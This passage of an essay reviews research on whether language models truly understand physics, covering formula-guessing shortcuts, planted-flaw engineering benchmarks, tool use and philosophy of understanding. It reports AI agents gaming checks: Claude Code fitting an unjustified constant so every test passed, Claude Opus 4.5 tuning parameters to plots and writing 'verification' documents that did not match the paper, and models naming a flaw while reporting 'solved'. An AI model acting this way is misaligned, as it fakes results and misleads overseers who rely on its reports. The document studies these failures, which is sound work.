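Ren and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because the detector missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. That was true of the experts' sample, where shortcuts were common. Where shortcuts are rare, a detector can miss 42% of them and still overstate the rate, because it has many more sound solutions to flag by mistake. The comparison between models is more informative. Weaker models generally took more shortcuts, which makes sense if a model guesses when it can't find a derivation.

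The physics column also includes shortcuts that led to wrong answers, even though the definition requires a correct one, and this makes a large difference. In a separate test on hard problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 10.1% of their physics solutions, but only about one in seven of those reached the right answer. Not counting those correct answers would lower the models' accuracy from 28.1% to 26.7%. So guessing formulas was fairly common but added little to these models' physics scores.

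Shortcuts were least common on PHYBench, at 16%, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that formulas are harder to search for than whole numbers.

### Telling a model not to guess

Ren and colleagues also tested whether instructions could discourage shortcuts. The strictest version told the model to name its method before starting, forbade guessing a formula and fitting its constants, and required a label on each key step as derived or guessed. If any key step was a guess, the model had to answer that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The researchers tried this on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems:

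| Subject and instruction | Shortcuts | Accuracy | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, standard | 32.4% | 52.8% | 41.8% |
| Mathematics, strictest | 8.3% | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| Physics, standard | 10.1% | 28.1% | 26.7% |
| Physics, strictest | 4.3% | 21.2% | 20.9% |

In mathematics, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, mostly from the loss of correct answers reached by shortcuts. Correct solutions without a shortcut fell by only 1.2 points. In physics, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, and 5.8 of those points came from solutions that the detector had classified as sound. This may be because physicists often rely on known results and approximations, and a model that has to label these as guesses may stop working on problems it could solve. A milder instruction, to prove that the answer was the only possible one, reduced physics shortcuts by the same amount, with about half the loss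 of sound solutions.

Ren and colleagues suspect that answer-based reward encourages shortcuts, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation. They did not test this by training a model.

### A fitted constant in a research program

In research, a fitted constant can pass even a detailed comparison with reference values. Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, describes supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. An established program supplied reference values for nine curves. Near the end of the project, seven curves matched, but two were off by 1–2%.

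The agent added a number, α, to an existing term and tried values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.27, all nine curves came within 1% of the reference and every test passed, but the theory gives no basis for 0.27. The real error was in how the program treated ripples that sound waves in the early universe left in the distribution of galaxies. The motion of matter blurs these ripples by an amount that depends on the viewing direction, but part of the program assumed equal blurring in every direction. The same assumption had already delayed another part of the project for 33 of its 57 sessions. Correcting the assumption took three lines of code and no fitted constant.

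A limiting-case test helped expose the problem. With α set to zero, the errors rose above 1%, which Nguyen took as a sign that α was compensating for a defect. That result alone is weak evidence, because removing a genuine term would also worsen the fit. Stronger evidence came when Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, and the agent confirmed that α appeared in neither the theory nor the reference program. The agent had not raised the question itself. Its instructions had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

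This is one physicist's account of one project, and the fitted constant lasted less than an hour. Still, the case closely resembles the pendulum example, because Nguyen expected the constant 0.27 to fail for a universe with different properties, just as 2π√(l/g) fails for a wide swing.

### Checks that were never done

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz found a more basic problem, in which a model reported checks it had not done. In December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles from a collider. It produced a professional-looking draft in three days. When he read the draft closely, he found that the model had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. In one plot, the model had left out a source of uncertainty it judged too large, then smoothed the curve.

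One standard check was to expand the new formulas in powers of the strength of the force and compare the first few terms with known results. When asked to do this, the model wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In another case, its code had to reduce to a known expression when a certain factor equalled 1, and the model had multiplied that expression by the factor. The product is physically incorrect but always has the right limit, so checking the limit could not reveal the error.

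When Schwartz specified the standard cross-checks himself and went through them with the model step by step, each check took the model about five minutes and revealed bugs. The model could do the checks but could not identify which ones the calculation needed. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini review the work. Agreement between the models helped but was not enough, because in a few places all three missed terms. They also could not resolve a stray log(4π), which no unit check would catch because it is a pure number.

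The finished paper contained a new theorem, and Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution. Models have also improved since then. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems whose answers are hard to guess. The problems require numerical results, and some include values for irrelevant quantities. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them, a score it could hardly have reached by guessing formulas. Weaker models did make mistakes of this kind. For a problem in four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them.

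But Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, and each problem had a reference answer. Schwartz had no known final result to compare with, and Nguyen's reference values did not reveal the fitted constant. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) recommend that a second agent check units and physical plausibility without seeing the first agent's reasoning. They have not yet measured how much their rules help. That check alone might have missed α = 0.27, which is a pure number and gave plausible curves. Their rule to record where every value came from would have shown that the number came from a search and not from the theory.

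## Do current models catch engineering errors that no unit check reveals?

DeepSeek-R1 usually failed to repair the Mars solution when the planted error left the units intact, but that result comes from a single problem and an early-2025 model. In September and October 2026, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, tested 14 models, including some of the strongest then available, on mechanics problems. Their 30 problems come in pairs. One version in each pair is consistent, and the other changes a single value or assumption so that the situation it describes can't exist. The change doesn't affect the units, so a unit check can't detect it. Unlike in the Mars experiment, the mistake is in the question, and the model writes the whole solution itself.

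### A gauge reading that contradicts the beam

In one pair, a beam 7.8 metres long lies on a bed that pushes up wherever the beam presses into it, but never pulls the beam down. The beam carries loads of 130 kN at 3.7 metres from the left end and 510 kN at 6.2 metres. The problem also gives a gauge reading at the left end, which shows that the end has risen by 3.49 mm in the consistent version and sunk by 2.84 mm in the flawed one. Both versions have the same questions, such as how much of the beam touches the bed and how hard the bed pushes back.

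The beam obeys

EI w′′′′ + k w H(w) = loads

where w is the downward displacement, w′′′′ is its fourth derivative along the beam, EI is the beam's resistance to bending and k is the stiffness of the bed. H(w) equals 1 where the beam presses down and 0 where it has lifted off. A solver doesn't know in advance where the beam lifts off, so the contact region has to come out of the calculation.

The limiting case of a perfectly stiff beam shows which way the left end should move. The two loads act like a single load of 640 kN at 5.692 metres from the left end, or 2.108 metres from the right, and the bed's upward push must be centred there too. A stiff beam stays straight, so the pressure under it rises steadily from zero at the edge of the contact region to a maximum at the right end. The centre of this triangular pressure distribution is a third of its length from the right end, so the contact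 region is 3 × 2.108 = 6.32 metres long, which leaves the left 1.48 metres of the 7.8-metre beam lifted off the bed. The actual beam also bends, and about 2.15 metres of it lifts.

A solver can't conclude anything about a flexible beam from the stiff one, but has good reason to doubt the gauge. A limiting-case test can help expose this flaw, but the solver has to understand the situation well enough to choose the test and work out the result.

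### How the solvers certify each flaw

Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent numerical methods and kept a problem only if the methods agreed to one part in a million on each numerical answer. For the beam, the first method assembles exact formulas and searches for the edges of the contact region. The second works along the beam from one end and adjusts its starting values until the conditions at the other end hold. They also used the structural simulator OpenSees to check three of the five types of problem, including every flaw in them. For a gauge flaw, the simulation had to show the end lifting. The equations also have only one solution for given loads, so the beam has no second resting position in which the downward reading would be correct.

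The other four types of flaw are:

- a load greater than the one at which a two-span beam collapses;
- a "snap-through" switch made from a curved strip that is too shallow to snap;
- a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it would burst;
- a disk that the problem describes as tight on its shaft, although a spin test has loosened it.

In the last example, the hole in the disk starts out slightly smaller than the shaft, and this overlap holds the disk in place. Spinning stretches the hole permanently. In the flawed versions, the overlap is only 70–85% of the stretch, so the disk must be loose. Both quantities are lengths, so only comparing their sizes reveals the contradiction.

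The solvers prove that the statements in a problem contradict each other, but they don't identify which statement is wrong. An engineer with a real gauge might well trust the reading and question the assumed stiffness of the bed.

### Which models rejected the impossible problems

Yang and Wang asked the models to solve each problem, without tools or any warning about flaws. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". They counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer. The table's last column counts replies that identified the flaw, whatever their status.

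| Model | Valid versions solved (of 30) | Flawed versions rejected (of 30) | Flaw identified (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 26 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 20 |
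| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The top three models rejected every flawed version and solved every valid one, so they were not simply refusing difficult questions. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did refuse questions because they were difficult. It rejected 14 valid problems and 10 flawed ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

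Sonnet 5, by contrast, made a check on 14 of the 30 flawed versions that should have revealed the flaw, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, its reply correctly states that a lifted end would show zero or upward displacement. It then takes the gauge's downward reading as confirmation that the end stayed down, and gives answers for a beam in full contact with the bed. That inference would be sensible if the gauge were right, but the reply has no independent calculation from the loads to compare with the reading. The check therefore relies on the faulty value, like the failed check of the constant Martian temperature. Sonnet 5's low score is also partly due to the choice of problems, because Yang and Wang tried out candidate problem types on Sonnet 5 and mostly kept those it got wrong.

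Skill at solving the valid versions doesn't fully explain how often a model rejected the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved only 18 valid versions but rejected 28 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 25 and rejected 7. One reason may be that solving a valid problem requires five or six correct answers, whereas finding the flaw may take only one of them, such as the collapse load. Detection also depended on the type of flaw. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all six problems with a false gauge reading and none of the six with a loose disk.

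The perfect scores didn't carry over to simpler problems. On 20 single-topic problems with flaws such as missing or contradictory data, Opus 5.5 rejected 18, GPT-6-Astra 16 and GPT-5.6-Sol 13. Together, the seven best solvers missed these flaws 43 times, and in 25 of those cases the reply neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. This didn't happen in any of their 13 misses on the harder problems. Perhaps the harder problems force the check. To say what state an overloaded beam is in, a solver has to calculate the collapse load anyway, and the working then shows the contradiction. In a simpler problem, a model may be able to apply a familiar formula without testing the faulty statement.

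Models did much better when asked to look for a mistake. Yang and Wang planted a wrong step in each of 21 worked solutions and had 13 models review them. Twelve detected at least 19 of the errors, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 detected all 21. Some of the planted steps may have had inconsistent units, so this is weaker evidence about errors that no unit check reveals. But it suggests that the older models often missed flaws because they weren't checking for them.

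### Stating the flaw and reporting "solved"

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject a total of 12 flawed problems, although they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 cases, the model then solved a repaired problem and reported the original as "solved". Eight of these were beam problems, in which the model set the gauge reading aside and correctly calculated the lift-off. In two others, the load exceeded what the beam could carry, and Opus 5 based its answer on the largest load the beam could support. In the other, Fable 5.1 treated a supposedly tight disk as loose. In the twelfth case, Opus 5 stated that the load was impossible but used it anyway, and got a number that doesn't fit any state of the beam.

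Two language models, GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5, classified the replies without being told which model had written them. Their labels matched for 94% of 232 missed flaws, but no human expert checked the labels, and both models were among those tested. The finding about repairs is more reliable, because Yang and Wang compared the numbers in the replies with the correct answers to the repaired problems.

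An engineer reading one of these replies would probably notice the warning. Fable 5.1's reply about the beam, for example, calls the gauge reading inconsistent with the description of the bed. Software that reads only the status would treat the reply as a solved problem with numbers attached. In five of the 11 repairs, the explanation appeared only in the prose, not in the structured answer that a program would process.

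Opus 4.8 made less use of the flaws it identified. It identified the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those 8 it still gave numbers for the impossible state, such as the bending that remains in a beam after a load the beam could never have carried. Its remarks about the flaws resemble the decorative steps that Zhao and colleagues found in mathematical traces.

### Replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed"

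"Cannot solve" may not accurately describe the result when a model has found a contradiction but can solve everything else. Yang and Wang therefore reran four Anthropic models with the original format and with a second one that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The second format did not instruct the models to check the problem. A usage limit cut Sonnet 5's runs short, so its row covers only 16 pairs.

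| Model | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Both versions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The increase in rejections was statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. However, three models solved fewer valid problems, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems. Sonnet 5.5 made three more correct rejections but solved four fewer valid problems, a slight net loss. With so few problems, chance could account for some of these losses.

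The better label is probably only part of the explanation, because asking for the type of defect also hints that there may be one. In most of its original misses, Opus 4.8 had not stated the flaw at all, yet it rejected all 30 flawed versions under the new format. It could evidently detect these flaws, but it rarely did so when originally asked to solve the problem.

This second round also failed to reproduce the first round's large gap between Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8. In the first round, Opus 5 rejected 23 flawed versions and Opus 4.8 rejected 7, and two repeat runs of Opus 5 gave 26 and 29. About a day later, with the same prompts and model name, Opus 5 rejected only 12, while Opus 4.8 rejected 9. Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 valid versions. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the model behind the name had changed or whether its behaviour varies more than the earlier runs suggested.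 They also didn't classify the new replies, so Opus 5 may have stated the flaw in many of the 18 problems it failed to reject. The second round did reproduce the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, but on only 10 pairs.

### What the rejections imply for the thesis

Three models rejected all of these flawed problems and named the flaw every time, so at least some current models can catch errors that unit checks miss. If unit checks were the main source of robustness in all reasoning models, even the strongest should have accepted many of these problems.

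Qiu and colleagues could still be right about the models they tested, and a narrower version of their thesis could apply to newer ones. To reject the beam problem, a model compares a stated value with one it has calculated, which is a consistency check. But this check works only if the model has set up the physics correctly, so it is hard to call it a way around the physics. A flaw in the question may also be easier to challenge than a wrong equation in a half-finished solution that the user wants the model to continue.

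Yang and Wang's results also depend on the scoring method. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 stated 12 flaws but repaired the problems and reported them as solved, so scoring by status alone makes the models appear to have overlooked those flaws. The Mars experiment would have given such repairs full marks, so they can't explain DeepSeek-R1's failures there. Stating a flaw and then using it anyway, as Opus 4.8 sometimes did, could explain some of them.

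### What tools repair

A program that checked only units would have accepted all 30 flawed problems. Other software can do more than check units, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured in *PHYRD* which kinds of error it removes. They took published results in theoretical physics, changed one of the conditions and asked models what followed. Five models attempted 43 such problems, once without tools and once with software for symbolic calculation and looking up information. The table counts wrong answers to parts of problems, sorted by the main error, in the 209 cases where a model answered the same problem with and without tools.

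| Main error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Incomplete or unsupported answer | 74 | 50 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 |

With the tools, calculation errors fell by almost half, but conceptual errors did not fall. Calculation errors include wrong signs and coefficients, many of which a unit check would miss, so the tools offered more than a unit check could.

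One of the problems shows why calculation software may not help with concepts. It concerns a matrix with four eigenvalues and the projectors that pick out the part of the matrix belonging to each one. When only two eigenvalues merge, the sum of their projectors stays finite. In the changed problem, all four merge, and the sum for each pair grows without limit. Software can correctly evaluate the familiar formula for two merging eigenvalues, but the solver has to recognise that it no longer applies.

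Zhang, Chen and colleagues caution that the two settings also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so tools may not account for the whole change. The steady number of conceptual errors may also hide some progress, because each wrong answer has only one main label. If a tool removes a calculation error, a conceptual error in the same answer may be counted instead.

The overall benefit of tools varied between models. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max each solved nine more problems completely with tools, while GLM-5.2 solved one fewer. Qwen's calculation errors dropped from 50 to 16, but its conceptual errors dropped only from 26 to 24.

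### Setting up the physics before calculating

If tools leave conceptual errors in place, a better description of the physical situation might help more. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 400 problems under three conditions. The model worked from the question alone, from a set-up it had written itself, or from a set-up written by a stronger model. A set-up states what the problem asks for, the constraints, the governing laws and the equations that connect the quantities.

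The small model solved 18.0% of the problems when given only the question, 20.0% when it wrote its own set-up first, and 38.5% when given the stronger model's set-up. Writing a set-up first therefore helped little unless the set-up was good. The experiment doesn't fully separate physics from mathematics, since some of the algebra may already be done in a set-up that includes equations. Even with the stronger model's set-ups, the small model failed on more than 60% of the problems, so poor set-ups were not its only difficulty.

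Zhang, Guo and colleagues also trained models to write a set-up before calculating. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, this almost eliminated visible second thoughts. They sampled 500 answers before and after the training, and the share containing words or phrases such as "wait", "rethink" and "verify" fell from 61.8% to 1.0%. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.5 and 1.7 points on two sets of problems and rising by 2.5 points on a third. The trained model did better than the original when answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens, but the original caught up when it could write more.

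The researchers suggest that the original model used the extra text to revisit and correct earlier steps, while the trained model more often began with the right formulation. If so, written checks were partly compensating for a poor start, much as Qiu and colleagues proposed, and a better start made most of them unnecessary. Alternatively, if the training examples were tidy solutions with few such words, the model may have learned not to write them. The count also doesn't distinguish unit checks from other kinds of reconsideration.

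Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, took this approach to its extreme by removing the physics from engineering problems altogether. One of their originals describes a platform 2 metres wide that sinks 0.01 metres into water under a load of 60 kg, and asks how long it is. The platform pushes aside its load's weight in water, so the length is the mass divided by the width, the depth and the density of water. The rewritten problem states only

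x = 60/(2 × 0.01 × 1000)

and asks for the result, which is 3.

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models, and most scored highest when the problems were reduced to pure mathematics. On multi-step problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points when the question supplied the relevant formulas and constants, and another 15.5 when only the mathematics remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 2.4 and 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main challenge is translating the description into mathematics, not computation.

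The platform example suggests a more cautious reading. In its rewritten version, the algebra is already done, so the solver only has to do arithmetic. The gain therefore reflects both knowing the physics and having the equation already rearranged. The bare version also contains no units, so most models did best on problems where a unit check was impossible. These models date from early 2025 or before, and Gemini's small gains suggest that translation was already much less of an obstacle for the stronger ones.

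Extra guidance doesn't always help, either. When Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave six models written hints for Olympiad-style physics problems in *PHYSELITE*, accuracy changed by at most half a point. Diagrams of the physical process raised it by 0.3 to 2.7 points. The models may have had more trouble picturing the process than following an argument about it, or the diagrams may have given away more of the solution.

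### Training with an outside verifier

An outside verifier can also improve a model during training. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, used GPT-4o to compare small models' solutions with the known correct ones and find the first wrong step. The reward for a solution with n steps is

r = (number of the first wrong step)/(n + 1)

and a correct solution gets 1. In a nine-step solution, a first mistake at step 2 earns 0.2 and one at step 8 earns 0.8, so the model benefits from staying correct for longer even if it doesn't reach the right answer.

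The feedback depends on the kind of mistake. If the model has misread the question, the system prompts it to reread it. If the model has applied the wrong principle, the system looks up the relevant law in a collection of formulas. For a calculation error, the system runs code to get the correct value. The model then revises its solution, and training uses the reward for the revision.

After this training, LLaMA 3.2 3B averaged 64.4% accuracy on five sets of problems, compared with 44.8% for the original model prompted to reason step by step. In the best case for each type of error, the share of wrong answers with a calculation error fell from 56.9% to 23.5%, and the share with a conceptual error fell from 89.7% to 68.7%. Conceptual errors were again harder to remove, but here they did become less common.

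GPT-4o had access to the correct solution, which an engineer's checking software normally lacks. Without it, a verifier has to calculate the answer itself. Yang and Wang recommend adding a verifier that can reject an answer. For the beam, a structural solver could calculate the lift-off from the loads and compare it with the gauge. But someone has to specify in the solver that the bed can't pull. If they enter ordinary springs, which pull as well as push, the units will still be right but the calculated contact length will be wrong.

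## Are these checks a substitute for understanding or a part of it?

To reject the impossible beam problem, a model had to compare a gauge reading with a displacement it had calculated. That comparison is a consistency check, but the model could make it only after setting up the physics correctly. This is awkward for the view that such checks merely compensate for missing understanding. Qiu and colleagues do not set out that view as a formal argument, but it seems to need two premises:

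1. A correction shows understanding only if it comes from what the equation means physically.
2. Consistency checks work on the form of an equation, not on its meaning.

A correction that comes from a unit check shows little or no understanding. One that comes from a limiting-case test is better evidence of understanding, because a solver usually can't run a useful test of this kind without knowing how the physical system behaves.

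### How much physics each check requires

Hofmann and colleagues compare six strategies for making sense of an equation, including unit checks and limiting-case tests. They describe the unit check as "mostly algorithmic", because the solver has almost nothing to choose and can do the check only once per equation. In a limiting-case test, the solver has to choose the limit and cannot tell from the equation alone which limits are informative.

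Their example is an object falling through a fluid, with a drag force proportional to its speed. If the object has mass m and initial speed v₀, and k is the drag coefficient, its speed is

v(t) = gτ + (v₀ − gτ)e^(−t/τ), where τ = m/k

If a solver lets g go to infinity, the object's final speed also becomes infinite, which is plausible but reveals little about the formula. Letting t go to infinity is much more useful. Drag increases with speed until it balances the weight, and then the speed stays constant. Setting kv equal to mg gives a final speed of mg/k, whatever the initial speed was. The formula gives the same result, because the exponential term vanishes and leaves gτ, which is mg/k.

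Suppose the solver mistakenly writes 2gτ instead of gτ both times. The units are still right, the formula still gives v₀ at the start, and the final speed still goes to infinity as g does. But after a long time the formula gives 2mg/k, twice the speed at which the forces balance. To recognise this as an error, the solver has to know why the object stops accelerating.

Hofmann and colleagues divide each of the six strategies into three steps: choosing what to examine, doing the mathematics, and relating the result to the physical situation. Only the second step is mostly technical, so the premise that checks deal with form describes only one of the three steps in a limiting-case test.

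The two checks can still be more alike than this suggests. A solver who has memorised a list of standard limits and their expected results can run a limiting-case test almost mechanically. Units can also reveal something about the situation. The drag coefficient k is in kilograms per second, so m/k is a time, and it sets how quickly the object approaches its final speed. If the solver also knows that the initial speed stops mattering, units require the final speed to be a constant times mg/k, though that knowledge has to come from physics, not from the units.

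### What students do with the checks

*Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (Eichenlaub and Redish, 2018) argues that extreme cases connect equations with physical intuition. A student has to imagine what the system would do in the extreme case, work out what the formula gives there, and decide which to trust if they differ.

The researchers interviewed students from an introductory physics course for life scientists at the University of Maryland, some alone and some in groups, for about an hour. The students thought aloud while solving problems, and the interviewer sometimes suggested a strategy, such as examining extreme cases or thinking about dimensions. The study had no control group, and the researchers selected episodes that interested them instead of measuring how much the strategies helped. The interviews therefore show how students can use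 the checks, but not how often they succeed.

One problem asked for the area of an ellipse. Every student tested the case where the ellipse is a circle. A student called Alma (all names are pseudonyms) tried this on π((a + b)/2)², which correctly becomes πr² when a and b both equal r. But the correct formula, πab, passes the same test, and her final answer was wrong. A unit check could not have helped, because both formulas give an area. Testing a very thin ellipse would have helped, because its area should be close to zero, but the wrong formula gives πb²/4 when a = 0. No student tried this case without help. When the interviewer suggested "a long, skinny ellipse", most of them used it to find the right answer.

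These students knew what should happen in the limit but did not think to try it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar difficulty in Schwartz's collider project, where it could run the standard cross-checks but did not identify which ones the calculation needed.

Another student, Bert, worked on a frictionless problem in which a hanging block of mass m pulls a block of mass M by a string over a pulley. The correct acceleration is mg/(m + M), but a sign error gave him mg/(m − M), which has the right units. When the interviewer introduced extreme and special cases, Bert saw that his formula would make the blocks reverse direction depending on which was heavier, and he rejected it.

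He then adjusted the formula instead of reworking the derivation. He tried (M − m)/(mg), noticed that it gives a large acceleration when M is large, although a heavy block should be hard to move, and concluded that M had to be in the denominator. A unit check would also have ruled out this formula, because it has units of inverse acceleration. Bert never solved the problem. He even rejected the correct formula because he mistakenly thought swapping the two masses would leave it unchanged.

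Bert used his knowledge of physics to test his formulas, but he also used the tests in place of a derivation, like a solver who guesses a formula and adjusts it until it passes. A check can therefore draw on understanding and still replace a derivation.

In a third problem, three students had to find the stiffness of two springs joined end to end. They first answered k₁ + k₂. Later, the interviewer prompted them to imagine a very stiff spring joined to a soft one. They correctly reasoned that the softer spring would do most of the stretching, so the pair would be about as stiff as the softer spring. This contradicts their answer, which makes the pair stiffer than either spring. One of them, Myra, even wrote down

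T/k₁ + T/k₂ = T/k_series

where T is the tension. This is correct and only a short step from the answer, but the group did not take it up and went back to k₁ + k₂. A grader who saw only their final answer would have missed how much they understood.

A fourth group estimated how long a submersible would take to sink 1,000 metres. They ignored buoyancy and water resistance, and got about 14 seconds. Some members objected that the craft would reach a steady speed, but the group eventually accepted the answer as sensible. When the interviewer pointed out that the craft would hit the bottom at roughly 300 miles per hour, they burst out laughing. They had enough everyday knowledge to reject the answer, but only recognised the problem when they heard the speed in familiar units.

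The wider research that Hofmann and colleagues summarise is consistent with the difference between the two checks. Students rarely use such strategies unless asked, and several studies found that explicit teaching increased the use of some strategies more than others. Students learn dimensional analysis fairly early and reliably, whereas special and limiting cases take sustained practice. Some of this gap may reflect teaching time, because introductory courses cover dimensional analysis extensively.

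### Understanding as seeing consequences

The premise that understanding means using physical meaning to correct errors also needs to explain what it takes to grasp that meaning. One account in the philosophy of science treats understanding as an ability. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) bases it on whether a theory is intelligible to the scientists who use it. Intelligibility can depend on the context and change over time.

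In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) call a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. To understand a phenomenon, scientists also need an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. *Technological Understanding* (2025) summarises the underlying idea as the ability to use a theory to give an explanation.

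Some physicists have described understanding in much the same way. *Feynman 1947 letter on path integral for the Dirac equation* (Jacobson, 2024) transcribes a February 1947 letter in which Richard Feynman told a former classmate about his struggle with the Dirac equation, which describes electrons consistently with relativity. Feynman already knew the correct equation. By understanding it, he meant being able "to see some of the qualitative consequences" without solving it in detail.

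Feynman later attributed a similar idea to Paul Dirac. In a passage reproduced on the blog *physics by seat of pants* (2009), Feynman reports Dirac as saying that he understands an equation if he can figure out the characteristics of its solution without solving it. But in an interview with the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *What comes first, the equation or the explanation?*, Feynman suggested that Dirac may have exaggerated, because solving equations may provide the experience needed to understand them.

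By this standard, knowing the long-time limit of the falling object is a small example of understanding. A solver can see that the object will settle at a constant speed, and what that speed depends on, without solving the equation of motion. The limiting-case test checks the formula against this expectation. A unit check alone does not meet the standard, because a solver can confirm that the dimensions match without knowing what the object will do.

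However, the test of intelligibility applies to a whole theory, and a solver who finds one error has recognised only one of the theory's consequences. De Regt and colleagues also treat passing the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a solver who fails it may still understand the theory in some other way.

Their account also makes it harder to separate semantic from symbolic reasoning, because skill with symbols can be part of understanding even when it isn't enough for it. They count mathematical tractability among the qualities that help make a theory in theoretical physics intelligible, and physicists often use symmetries to make a difficult problem tractable. In astrophysics, some researchers understand a simulation by picturing how the system evolves, while others rely more on mathematical derivation. But de Regt and colleagues add that physicists usually want a derivation to have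 a physical interpretation, preferably one that reveals causes and mechanisms.

Other philosophers hold that understanding a phenomenon essentially means knowing a correct explanation of it. On this view, checks in general have a weaker claim to be part of understanding, because a unit check can prove a formula wrong without explaining why the system behaves differently. But a limiting-case test often relies on an explanation, such as the balance between drag and weight. So on both accounts, a well-chosen limiting-case test is closer to understanding than a unit check is.

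### Is remembering a law more genuine?

The response that Qiu and colleagues present as genuine reasoning includes the objection that gravity falls with the square of the distance. The model may simply have recalled this law. Recalling the law is more useful than checking units because the solver can use it to correct the wrong expression, but that doesn't make it a better sign of understanding.

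Hofmann and colleagues describe the knowledge behind a unit check as mostly factual, and a remembered law is also a fact. They discuss an earlier classification of how students use mathematics in physics, in which citing an established law counts as "invoking authority". They count only one of its four categories as making physical sense of an equation, the one in which a student compares the equation with the situation it represents.

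Eichenlaub and Redish give an example of students failing to apply a fact they remember. Physicists measure an electric field by placing a small test charge q in it and dividing the force on the charge by q, so E = F/q. Many students conclude from the formula that a larger test charge would give a weaker field. They overlook that the force increases in proportion to the charge, which leaves the field unchanged. Yet the students who made this mistake could all recite that the field does not depend on the test charge.

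A solver who knows why the inverse-square law holds can work out where it fails. Light from a very long, straight tube, for example, spreads over a cylinder instead of a sphere. The curved area of a cylinder grows in proportion to its radius, so the intensity near the tube falls as 1/r. A solver who had only memorised the law would probably apply it here and get the wrong answer.

### The same skill in a person and in a model

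A defender of the substitute view could accept all this and reply that choosing a good limit is a sign of understanding mainly in people. A student who can explain why a falling object reaches a steady speed can probably also sketch its motion and predict what would happen in a thicker fluid. These abilities tend to develop together in people, so one is evidence of the others. A model that has learned to produce correct answers might be able to check them without having the other abilities.

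This reply is about how strongly a skill indicates understanding, which depends on the ratio

P(skill | understanding) / P(skill | no understanding)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of students who understand a topic choose a revealing limit, compared with 10% of those who do not, a ratio of 8. If a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that a student understands, seeing the student choose such a limit should raise that estimate to 89%. Now suppose that 80% of models that understand the topic choose one, but so do 60% of those that do not, because training rewarded it. The ratio is then about 1.3, and the same observation raises a 50% estimate to only 57%.

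The reply is plausible for familiar limits. Physics textbooks list many of them with the expected results, and training that rewards correct final answers reinforces any check that helps the model fix a wrong one. The reply is less convincing when a model chooses an informative limit in an unfamiliar problem and correctly works out what should happen there, because a memorised list would help much less.

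The reply may also overestimate how reliably these abilities go together in people. The springs group knew how the pair should behave but couldn't find the formula, and the students who got the electric field wrong knew the relevant fact. Hofmann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers told primary-school children that a boat was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the two numbers to get an answer. A rough unit check would have stopped them, since adding animals to animals does not give years, but passing such a check would not prove that a child understood the question.

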